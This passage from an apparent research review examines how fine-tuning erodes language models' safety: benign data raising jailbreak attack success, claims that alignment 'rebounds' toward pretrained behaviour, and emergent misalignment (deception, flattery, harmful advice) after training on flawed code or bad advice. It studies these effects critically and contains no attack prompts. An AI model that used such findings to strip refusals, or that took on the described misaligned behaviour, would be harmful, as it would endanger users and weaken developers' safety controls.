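With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data produced more of this overlap and higher harmfulness than most harmless data did. One exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had picked because training on them breaks safety. It raised the LLaMA model's harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70 without clearly increasing the overlap. With LoRA, overlap did not clearly predict harmfulness. The LLaMA model was rated 1.10 after LoRA training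 on school mathematics or dialogue summaries, so neither measurably reduced its safety.

None of these experiments measured how damage grows with time. Researchers could test the exponent by saving checkpoints throughout a benign run and plotting damage against training time on logarithmic scales. The law predicts a line with a slope of 4.

### Refusal as late-layer routing

A model that starts complying with harmful requests may still detect that they are harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that benign fine-tuning leaves this detection largely intact but disrupts what they call "routing", the step in the last few layers that turns detection into a refusal.

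One study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. It started from the released version of each model and from two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. The extra training had brought the attack success rate to zero, but after fine-tuning on the 100 instructions, the rate was between 59.6% and 85.7% for all six versions. Choosing the instructions whose gradients conflicted least with safety usually reduced the damage to the Llama models but still left attack success above 50%, so a few unusual examples cannot explain the failure.

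To look for the change inside the Llama model, the researchers then measured sharpness, the largest response of the model's refusals to moving its weights in any one direction. Safety training had reduced sharpness by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Benign fine-tuning raised it again in the last layers. In the final layer it rose by a factor of 11.2, while a similar measure on science questions rose by a factor of 1.2.

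Guo and colleagues find that alignment flattens the region around the model's weights and that fine-tuning sharpens part of it. This does not fit easily with Springer and colleagues' account, in which an aligned model already sits in a region that is sharp for safety. But Guo and colleagues' measure of sharpness may partly reflect the model's confidence. If a model refuses with probability *p* in a two-way choice that depends on a single weight, the squared slope of the log-probability of refusal is (1 − *p*)². This rises about elevenfold when *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.967. The sharpening could therefore result from the model becoming less confident in its refusals, and need not be what made them fragile.

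Next, Guo and colleagues decoded the model's internal state after each layer. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher. They also copied internal states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one just before it wrote its first token. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing.

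That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the state after the final layer determines the next token almost by itself. Copying that state should restore nearly the whole preference wherever the damage is. The results from earlier layers are more informative. The effect of copying grew with depth, which suggests that the later layers contribute to the failure.

The best evidence that the models retain some information about what to refuse is how little it takes to restore their refusals. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after the 100-instruction fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 instructions. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut the rate in the most heavily safety-trained Llama model from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. This second result is less convincing, because an apology could make a model refuse almost any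 request, including harmless ones.

The damage also extended beyond refusals. In the Llama model with 256 safety examples, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 52.5% after the same 100 instructions. The corresponding Qwen model lost only three points, which fits the routing account better.

LoRA offered some protection. After LoRA fine-tuning on 100 instructions, the attack success rate rose from zero to 24.5% and 11.0% for the two Llama versions with extra safety training, but fell from 6.2% to 2.4% for the released version. After 5,000 instructions, all three rates were between 31.2% and 58.8%. Restricting how the weights can change therefore delays the loss of refusals but does not prevent it.

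### Tolerance without attraction

The attack success rate is nearly constant across the floor of a safety basin, so there is no slope that could draw a model back towards the aligned weights. The floor is like a level table, where a nudged marble stays where it stops, rather than a valley, where it would roll back. The formal definition of a safety basin in *AsFT* (2025) does not mention training.

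Peng et al. and Chen et al. added noise to the weights of aligned models and measured the altered copies, but did not then train those copies to see where their weights would move.

The available fine-tuning results give little sign that ordinary training draws a model back to safety. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on either 100 or 5,000 ordinary instructions. Attack success rates were 59.6% to 85.7% with 100 instructions and 67.6% to 74.8% with 5,000, so the longer training did not make the models much safer. It also ruined much of their general knowledge, so this is not a clean test, but refusals clearly did not return.

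Models stayed safe, or became safe again, when the training data included examples of safe behaviour. Peng and colleagues found that mixing them into harmful data kept the attack success rate near zero and left LLaMA2 inside its safety basin. The repairs by Guo and colleagues also relied on safety examples. In both cases the loss rewarded refusing, so any pull towards safety came from the new data, not from the shape of the safety basin.

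Researchers could test for attraction directly by adapting the perturb-and-retrain procedure of Kwok and colleagues. They would add different amounts of noise to copies of an aligned model, enough in some cases to push the copy out of the safety basin, and then give every copy the same further training. If the copies became equally safe again, that training would have an attractor with safe behaviour, and the largest amount of noise from which they recovered would show how far the attractor's basin extends. Running the test with and without refusals in the training data would show whether the attraction depends on them.

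## Does further training pull a model back to its pretrained behaviour?

Refusals in the training data can pull a damaged model back towards safety. Some researchers think there is always a pull in the opposite direction too. Pretraining uses far more data than post-training, so in their view an aligned model tends to revert to its pretrained behaviour whenever further training disturbs it. Of the claims about fine-tuning, this one comes closest to describing a true attractor.

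The marble in the double valley returns to a valley floor from either side, slows down as it arrives, and then behaves exactly like a marble that never left, since its position alone determines its next step. If pretrained behaviour is an attractor of this simplest kind, fine-tuned models should do the same three things when trained further. They should do so even when the new data do not favour the pretrained behaviour, because any model moves towards its training data, and the data alone could otherwise explain the return.

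### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the tendency to revert "elasticity". The paper won a Best Paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

Their theory treats training as compression. A model that gives the next token a probability *p* can store that token in −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. A lower loss therefore means a shorter code.

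Suppose a model has learned a large dataset D₁ (the pretraining text) and a small one D₂ (the alignment examples), and a still smaller dataset D₃ then disturbs it. The central theorem compares how much worse the model becomes at compressing the first two. Up to a constant factor,

(change for D₂) / (change for D₁) ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, further training worsens the model's fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring. The same force acts on both springs, but the stiffer one stretches much less.

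The theorem is weaker evidence for an attractor than the comparison with a spring suggests. A released spring returns to its old length, but the theorem describes only how fast the model loses its fit to each dataset, and a model can lose its alignment without regaining its pretrained behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the model learned all three datasets as one pool. In practice the model learns them one after another, and the latest data can affect it far more than their share of the total would suggest, as the 164 contrary examples about trading voyages did.

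Even for pooled data, the theorem can't be right as stated. Before D₃ is added, the pooled model is the best possible compressor of D₁ and D₂ together. A very small change to that model leaves their total code length the same, so if one dataset takes up more space, the other must take up less. In the theorem both get worse, because its proof drops a term as large as the ones it keeps. With that term restored, the theorem's ratio between the sizes of the two changes still holds, but adding D₃ makes the alignment data compress slightly better and the pretraining data slightly worse. The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments.

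### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues looked for two effects. One is resistance, which means that a model moves back towards its earlier behaviour more easily than it moves forward. To test this, they split a fine-tuning dataset into three parts, trained a pretrained model on each in turn, and saved a checkpoint after every part. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts, then trained later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers and earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers. Training on the earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes large (0.167 against 0.235) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

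This is weak evidence of a pull, because the two directions use different target texts. Loss cannot fall below the unpredictability of the text itself, so going back would also look easier if earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers.

Rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model loses its alignment faster. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. These were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models trained on more positive examples had better scores before the negative training, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off. It was steeper in larger Qwen models and in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model. On the film reviews, the pattern also appeared when the negative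 examples came first, and when the second stage used direct preference optimisation.

Most of this would happen without any pull towards pretraining, because the second stage trained each model on the opposite of what it had just learned. The loss was therefore high and the gradient large, so the model moved quickly until it fitted the new data. The result for later checkpoints may have another cause, since Springer, Goyal and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model more fragile under fine-tuning of any kind.

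The order in which the models finished is harder to explain. If a model's score alone determined how it responded to the same training, and each training step were small, the models with the best scores would have kept their lead, but they finished last. Something the score does not capture must have affected how they responded to the negative examples.

### Partial support from ordinary data

A better test uses new data that are not the opposite of the alignment data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* fine-tuned aligned models on ordinary instructions and measured how far their outputs diverged from those of the pretrained and aligned versions. It compared training on the 20% of examples with the largest gradients to training on the 20% with gradients closest to the median.

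| Model and training examples | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts, but the LLaMA model remained much closer to its aligned version. Many of these examples were classification or factual questions with very short answers, while aligned models tend to write long ones, so some of the shift may come from learning to give short answers.

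The same work checked whether these examples' gradients pointed along the line between the aligned and pretrained weights. It found a slight difference in the last layer, where the similarity in one part of the Qwen model was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones, but no difference in the middle layers.

Even if further training brings back a model's pretrained behaviour, it does not do so by returning the weights to the base checkpoint. The short harmful fine-tuning run by Chen and colleagues made the aligned Qwen2.5-7B stop refusing, but it moved the weights by less than 0.3% of the distance to the base checkpoint.

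### A rebound force and a driving force

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) starts from a single training step. Its alignment score S is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, averaged over prompts. "Aligned" can mean having any property a judge can check, such as safety or a favourable tone.

The simplest case is an answer of one token. Let *a* be the probability that the token is aligned. Let A(v) be the probability of each token *v* given that the answer is aligned, and B(v) the same for unaligned answers. The training data contain token *v* with frequency p(v). To a first approximation, one step of supervised fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the score by

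ΔS = η a(1 − a) × (rebound force + driving force)

The two forces also depend on a kernel, a table of how much a step that raises one token's raw score raises every other token's. With the identity kernel, there is no such spillover, and the forces are

rebound = −a Σ A(v)² + (1 − a) Σ B(v)²

driving = Σ ( A(v) − B(v) ) p(v)

The sums of squares measure how narrow the model's answers are. A sum is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0.1 if it is spread evenly over ten. Suppose 90% of the model's output is aligned and always the same token, such as a stock refusal, while the unaligned 10% is spread evenly over ten tokens. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the aligned output is also spread evenly over ten tokens, the force is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The model is equally aligned in both cases, but the rebound is about eleven times stronger when the aligned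 output is always the same token.

The training data affect the score through the driving force. If the data consist entirely of the stock refusal, the driving force is +1, which outweighs the rebound of −0.89, so the score rises. If the data are spread evenly over the ten unaligned tokens, the driving force is −0.1, and the score falls faster than it would from the rebound alone.

The pretrained model does not appear in these formulas, although the name "rebound" suggests a pull towards it. If the training data match the model's current output exactly, the driving force is +0.89, the two forces cancel and the model stays where it is. If the data are instead spread evenly over all eleven tokens, the driving force is zero, and the rebound alone lowers the aligned share until it reaches one in eleven, the aligned share in the data. The rebound force is therefore one part of the model's ordinary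 movement towards its training data, and the share of aligned answers after pretraining does not affect where the model stops.

The factor a(1 − a) also complicates the claim that deeper alignment is easier to reverse. With the stock refusal and no driving force, the score falls by 0.080η in one step when *a* is 90%, but only by about 0.010η when *a* is 99%. The rebound force is stronger at 99%, but a(1 − a) is much smaller, so the score falls less.

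For longer answers, Huang and colleagues add up the forces over every position in the answer, weighting each position by how likely the model is to write the text before it. They assume that the kernel stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, which limits the result to fairly light training. They could not measure either force in a real model because the kernel is far too large, so their experiments only check whether models behave as the formula predicts.

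### Coming back from both directions

Huang and colleagues gave base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families a short warm-up on Alpaca, then trained them in two opposing stages. They trained some models on safe answers and then unsafe ones, and others on bad advice, which produced emergent misalignment, and then good advice. In the second stage, both groups quickly returned to the score they had before the first, however long the first had lasted.

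A return from both sides is what an attractor requires, but the second stage again used opposite data, so the destination could be the data's doing. The researchers therefore ran another test in which the second stage used Alpaca's ordinary instructions. They first taught models to refuse harmful requests with four sets of answers:

- one fixed refusal sentence
- ten refusal sentences
- varied answers written by a Qwen model
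- the same answers rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic or technical

Among models with equal starting safety scores, those with narrower training lost their safety faster, whether they were further trained on unsafe answers or on Alpaca. This fits the formula's dependence on narrowness. It does not show that models return to their pretrained behaviour, because Alpaca was also the warm-up data. Further training on Alpaca returned the models to a state that Alpaca had helped create.

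Evidence from further training on data unrelated to the baseline counts against a pull back towards it. Tice and colleagues withdrew their early report of a drift back after benign fine-tuning. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) found that a narrowly trained model could go well past its starting point. Sheikh used LoRA to train two copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, one on 579 solutions repeated about eight times each and the other on 4,480 solutions used once each. Both copies, and the base model without this training, were then trained on everyday instructions.

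| Model | Accuracy before the instructions | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Solutions seen once | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Solutions repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% |

The model trained on repeated solutions ended more than eight points below the 94.5% expected if the base model's behaviour were an attractor. After a harsher stage of training on puzzles with bare answers, it scored 22.5%, while the base model still scored 91.7%. A third copy trained on the same 579 problems, but with a new solution each time, and its score did not drop, so repeating the solutions caused the loss.

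Sheikh proposes an explanation in which narrow training could make a model fragile without giving it a tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to each set of weights it adapts. Repetition makes these matrices larger, so each later update moves the model about 1.6 times as far. When he merged the trained matrices into the model and started new ones, training on everyday instructions did not damage the model, though a harsher stage still did. He has not tested this explanation directly.

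### Slowing down

Ji and colleagues interpret the levelling-off in their scores as a sign that the models had come close to their pretrained behaviour. The levelling-off does at least distinguish elasticity from the fourth-power law of Springer, Lee and colleagues, in which damage starts slowly and accelerates. But a share of safe answers cannot fall below zero, so any steep fall must eventually slow. The factor a(1 − a) also shrinks near either end of the score's range. Slowing is evidence of an attractor at the pretrained behaviour only if the scores settle at the pretrained level, and in Ji and colleagues' tests the final score depended on how much positive training came first.

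Huang and colleagues' method suggests that their models' scores did not settle at the original baseline either. To find checkpoints that matched it, they tested the models every 128 steps to see roughly when the score reached the baseline, then tested every step in that stretch. Their rule also allowed for a score that had already passed the baseline. They would not have needed such a close search if the scores had settled there.

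### The way back leaves a trace

Huang and colleagues used the matched checkpoints to test whether a model that has returned to its earlier behaviour acts like one that never changed. They trained these checkpoints again on the first-stage data. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the data, even though they all started from almost the same score. Huang and colleagues found this with safe answers, bad advice and both kinds of film review, and call it the rehearsal priming effect.

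They also found the trace without retraining, by measuring the probability each checkpoint assigned to the answers from the first stage. The table gives the average log-probability per token for Gemma-2-2B over three runs. Values closer to zero mean higher probability.

| Steps in the first stage | Safe answers | Bad advice | Favourable film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −1.380 | −2.326 | −2.990 |
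| 128 | −1.148 | −2.164 | −2.882 |
| 256 | −1.106 | −2.188 | −2.875 |
| 512 | −1.072 | −2.100 | −2.869 |
| 1,024 | −1.044 | −2.143 | −2.863 |

For the safe answers, the typical probability of a token rose from about 25% in the base model to 35% after the longest first stage, even though the models no longer gave safe answers more often than at the start. Some of the difference between the first two rows may come from the second stage, which also taught the models how people answer such prompts. Testing a model trained only on the second stage would have shown how much. But the probability rose further with a longer first stage, clearly for safe answers and film reviews and noisily for bad advice, which is hard to explain unless the models kept something from that stage.

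Other kinds of model keep such traces too. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German and then switched them to French. These models later reached 70% accuracy in German in 14.3% fewer steps than models never trained on it, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with English. The advantage therefore came mostly from the earlier German training, not from having learned an extra language. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters replaced the earliest layers.

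Models can retain a real but very small trace of earlier training. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), language models relearned a forgotten fact faster than they learned a new one, but the advantage peaked at about the second update, was nearly gone by the sixteenth, and amounted to less than one training step. Sheikh's damaged model had kept much more, since five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of its lost accuracy.

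The pretrained state therefore fails the test of memory, at least over runs of this length. The data look more like the earlier model that predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, in which training can restore the sum of the two weights without changing their difference. If the safety score depends only on the sum, it returns to its old value, but the difference still reflects the intervening training and can affect how the model responds to different data. This matters most for safety after a misaligned model has been repaired. Huang and colleagues found that a model with emergent misalignment could regain normal scores after training on good advice, then become broadly misaligned again within a few steps of training on bad advice.

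Such records may eventually fade. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules, but their ability to interpret them began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training, as the random noise in each update accumulated in the weights. Halving the learning rate doubled the time until the models stopped using the rules and quadrupled the time until they could no longer interpret them.

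Luo and colleagues could delay or prevent this slow loss by adding a term to the training objective that pulled the weights towards their pretrained values. Without that term, the models kept drifting away from what they had learned in pretraining, so ordinary fine-tuning evidently had no comparable pull. A record of earlier alignment might fade in the same way, but Huang and colleagues trained on only 8,192 examples per stage, which is probably too few to show whether it does.

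## Does the same fine-tuning give the same result in different models and seeds?

Huang and colleagues compared checkpoints that had nearly the same safety scores but different histories, and found that they responded differently to the same further training. Models from different developers have much less in common, so the same fine-tuning might affect them very differently. Emergent misalignment is a good test case because many groups have trained a wide range of models on the same few datasets.

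Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, in a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws. This copy gave misaligned answers to their eight open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while a copy trained on secure code did not. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the researchers had chosen those eight questions because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

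Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. On the same eight questions, 7.5% of the answers were misaligned after training on flawed code and 0.2% after training on secure code. The effect is therefore real in GPT-4o, but the misalignment rates in the two experiments differed by more than a factor of two.

### Twelve open models

Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each on flawed code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second seed for all but one model. The score is the secure-code copy's average alignment, on a ten-point scale, minus the flawed-code copy's, which removes whatever harm any fine-tuning on code would do. The table shows eight of the models.

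| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.06 | +4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | +1.34 | +2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | +1.02 | +1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | +0.99 | +2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | +0.34 | +1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | +0.33 | −0.37 |
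| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three other models did so with one seed, and the rest with neither.

The count of two in twelve depends partly on the cutoff for significance, p = 0.05. Llama-3.1-70B missed it with one seed at p = 0.051. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored higher (+1.34) than Qwen3-235B (+1.02), which passed, but missed the cutoff because the measurement was much noisier for the DeepSeek model.

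In this experiment, the starting model affected the scores much more than the seed did. By a rough estimate, across the 11 models with two seeds, differences between models account for about 84% of the variance in scores, and differences between seeds of the same model account for the other 16%. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, the most extreme case, the models' share is still about 72%.

Some of the 16% comes from measurement error in the scores rather than from the seed. For seven of the models, the published p-values are exact enough to work out the size of this error, which would produce differences between seeds about as large as those observed. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is an exception. Its two scores differ by 0.70, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so the seed probably did matter for that model.

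Larger models tended to show larger effects (a correlation of 0.67). But the trend depends on the few models with more than 200 billion weights, and two of those are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1.

Comparing a base checkpoint with its post-trained version keeps size and pretraining fixed. Post-trained DeepSeek-V3.1 showed about twice the effect of its base checkpoint, while post-trained Qwen3-30B showed less than half the effect of its base checkpoint. The base-checkpoint measurements are noisy, but they show no sign that post-training consistently raises or lowers susceptibility.

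Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with better alignment at the start lost more of it during training on flawed code (a correlation of −0.60). This correlation may not show that a model's starting state determines the outcome, because a model with a high initial score has more room to drop, and any error that inflates that score also inflates the measured drop. When they instead used the difference in score between the flawed-code and secure-code copies, the correlation shrank to −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero.

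### Stopping before the misalignment appears

In most of the affected runs, the model learned to write flawed code before it became broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and found the last one where the flawed-code copy was not significantly worse than the secure-code copy. By that checkpoint, the models in the seven runs with emergent misalignment had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and at least 90% in five runs. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of its 40 updates, and its alignment dropped steeply afterwards.

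The safe stopping point varied between seeds. Qwen3-235B could train safely for 24 updates with one seed, learning 97% of the task, but for only 12 with the other, learning 75%. A developer would therefore have to test the checkpoints of each run. A difference that is too small to be statistically significant may still exist.

Stopping early did not always remove the tendency to give misaligned answers. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 both looked safe at the stopping point, but fine-tuning had changed them by different amounts. When told to be malicious, or given instructions that mentioned insecure code, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time. That was much closer to the fully trained copy (52% to 53%) than to the secure-code copy (21% to 27%). The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved more like its secure-code copy.

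OpenAI does not give customers the intermediate checkpoints this method needs, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 98% of its performance on the coding task, and about three quarters of the misalignment disappeared. Step size therefore affects misalignment too, as it affected whether BERT's fine-tuning was reproducible.

### A second comparison with a different ranking

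Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, mostly bad advice of various kinds. They tested eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the shift is

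Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that goes from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, because it got worse by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80.

Averaged over all the datasets, the shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Llama-3.3-70B, which had shown no consistent effect in the experiment on flawed code, had the second-largest shift, 0.306. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Schreiber and Goldstein found their strongest effects in models larger than any Domingues and colleagues tested, the largest of which has 70 billion weights, and because the training data differed. When Domingues and colleagues used the flawed code and asked Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the average rate of misaligned answers across their models was zero to two decimal places.

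The models with the lowest scores may have learned little from the fine-tuning, which would leave them with no narrow behaviour to generalise. Two of the datasets taught a behaviour that the benchmark also measures, making things up in one and flattering the user in the other. Domingues and colleagues checked whether each model had learned the behaviour, using the few test questions on subjects absent from the training data. The behaviour rose substantially in six models, with shifts of 0.22 to 0.995, but the shifts were only 0.01 and 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B and zero in Qwen3.8-27B.

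The researchers suggest a technical reason for Qwen3.8-27B's result. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and their LoRA set-up did not modify the corresponding part of the other 48. They also used one learning rate for every model. The same recipe may have trained some models much less strongly than others, in which case the ranking would be weak evidence of how stable each model's safe behaviour was before fine-tuning.

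The choice of test questions added little uncertainty. For Gemma-3-12B, the 95% interval ran from 0.213 to 0.225. Two judge models from different companies also ranked the eight models in the same order. But each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the intervals don't include variation between seeds. Models close together in the middle of the ranking could change order if the training were repeated with different seeds.

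### One starting model, different data

Changing the data can matter as much as changing the model. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced flawed code with reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became significantly misaligned, compared with 7 of 23 runs on code. This is partly expected because their test includes questions about harm and safety that resemble the medical data. Early stopping no longer helped because the misalignment appeared long before the models had learned 90% of the task.

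The two datasets gave the same result in ten of the 12 models, which became less truthful either after both kinds of training or after neither. That would fit a lasting difference between the starting models, but with only 12 models it could be chance (p = 0.07).

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The rates of misaligned answers on 168 questions were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. On a separate set of nine questions, they were 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7%. Changing the questions raised every rate by 12 to 16 points, more than the largest gap between copies on the first set, but the order of the copies stayed the same. Scores from studies that use different questions are therefore not comparable, though rankings within one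 study are safer.

They then searched the three copies for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that contributed most to misaligned answers. Of 368 candidates, three heads were among the top five in all three copies, far more overlap than chance would give, so different harmful data had evidently changed the same parts of the checkpoint. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's cut the misalignment rate from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy, and by smaller amounts in the other two.

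This similarity may be limited to data of similar form, since all three datasets consist of questions from people seeking advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in models fine-tuned on different data. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In copies of Olmo-3.1-32B, it was 0.77 between medical and financial advice but −0.04 between medical advice and flawed code. Removing the flawed-code direction from the copy fine-tuned on medical advice made that copy more misaligned. So even from one checkpoint, different kinds of harmful data do not all seem to produce the same emergent misalignment.

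The form of the data also affects how much misalignment fine-tuning produces. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote datasets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code. For example, a false claim about blood donation became a function that returned the wrong answer. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

Answer length, an even more superficial property, at first misled Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment fell sharply after only 40 examples of sound advice and did not come back in the third stage, as if the model had settled in a safe basin. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the repaired model became misaligned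 again. The experiment shows that a quirk of the data can produce an apparent attractor, though with only one starting model it can't show how often length has this effect.

### Seeds and measurement error in refusal tests

Experiments on refusals give a separate estimate of how much chance contributes. Fraser and colleagues produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained both on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds and up to five passes through the data. They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions.

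The direction of the change did not depend on the seed. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose for both models and both datasets, and further passes through the data either raised it more or left it at the higher level. Training the Llama model on its own answers did much less damage, so most of the harm came from the new content of the answers rather than from updating the weights.

The size of the change was less certain. The widest spread between seeds was nine points, among Llama models after four passes through Dolly. That spread combines the effect of the seed with the random wording of the models' answers. With 440 requests and a true rate of about 78%, random wording adds a standard error of up to 2 percentage points, so five tests of one unchanged model could easily spread over 4 or 5 points. The nine-point spread was also the largest of 20, one for each combination of model,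 dataset and number of passes, and the largest of that many is likely to be wide partly by chance. The seed's own effect was probably smaller than nine points, but a single run could still mislead someone comparing two similar models.

Results from hosted models such as GPT-4o may reflect the fine-tuning service as well as the starting checkpoint. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during or after training.

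### Resistance depends on the training method

The effect of harmful fine-tuning on a model's safety can depend on both the fine-tuning method and the starting model. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used six fine-tuning methods to train four open chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights on harmful answers. Gemma 2 resisted five of the methods but lost much of its safety under the sixth. The other three models were easier to misalign.

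The harmful training also made the models more alike. Before it, they differed a good deal in which categories of harmful request they refused. Afterwards, most of those differences were gone, and the pattern of failures resembled the training data more than it resembled any model's earlier strengths. This is consistent with training strong enough to remove the influence of the starting point, but scores near the maximum would also look alike because they have little room to differ.

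Repair also worked better on some models than on others. Some methods of further safety training made a Gemma 2 model that had withstood the harmful training less safe. A developer can't assume that a safety procedure tested on one model will be harmless in another.

### Predicting which answers will go wrong

If the starting model matters, examining it before fine-tuning should reveal something about the result. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested this using a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a question. It measured how strongly each question's activations pointed along 150 random directions, then fitted a formula to predict from these measurements how harmless the answer would be after fine-tuning. The formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness across questions. The activations could come from either the pretrained checkpoint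 or its post-trained version.

The harmlessness scores of the pretrained model's own answers were a weaker predictor of the scores after harmful fine-tuning. The correlation was about 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. This counts against the idea that a misaligned model has simply returned to its pretrained behaviour.

Li, Dai and colleagues found a simpler predictor. They averaged the original model's activations over the training questions and measured how far each new question was from that average. The closer a new question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Single questions are less predictable than these correlations suggest, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to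 20 questions and reported the layer that worked best.

Both predictors distinguish between questions put to a single model. Neither study tested whether they can also predict which of two starting models will become more misaligned. The studies therefore show that the effect of fine-tuning has a pattern, but they don't show that it comes from pretraining.

Chance can also make one run look safer than another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* searched for a learning schedule that led to a safer solution. It recorded the largest safety advantage that any run had over one that fitted the training data less well. This advantage shrank steadily as the test grew, which suggests that much of it was measurement noise. The search covered only one model, Qwen2.5-32B, so a different starting checkpoint might still have led to a safer solution.

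### Changing only the start

Released models differ in size, design, pretraining data and post-training, so these comparisons do not show that the models started in different basins of attraction. A cleaner comparison would change only the pretraining data.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* varies the pretraining data in experiments with small models and artificial tasks. When the misaligned share of that data rose from 32.5% to 100%, the misalignment that spread to other subjects after narrow fine-tuning stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest task and rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest.

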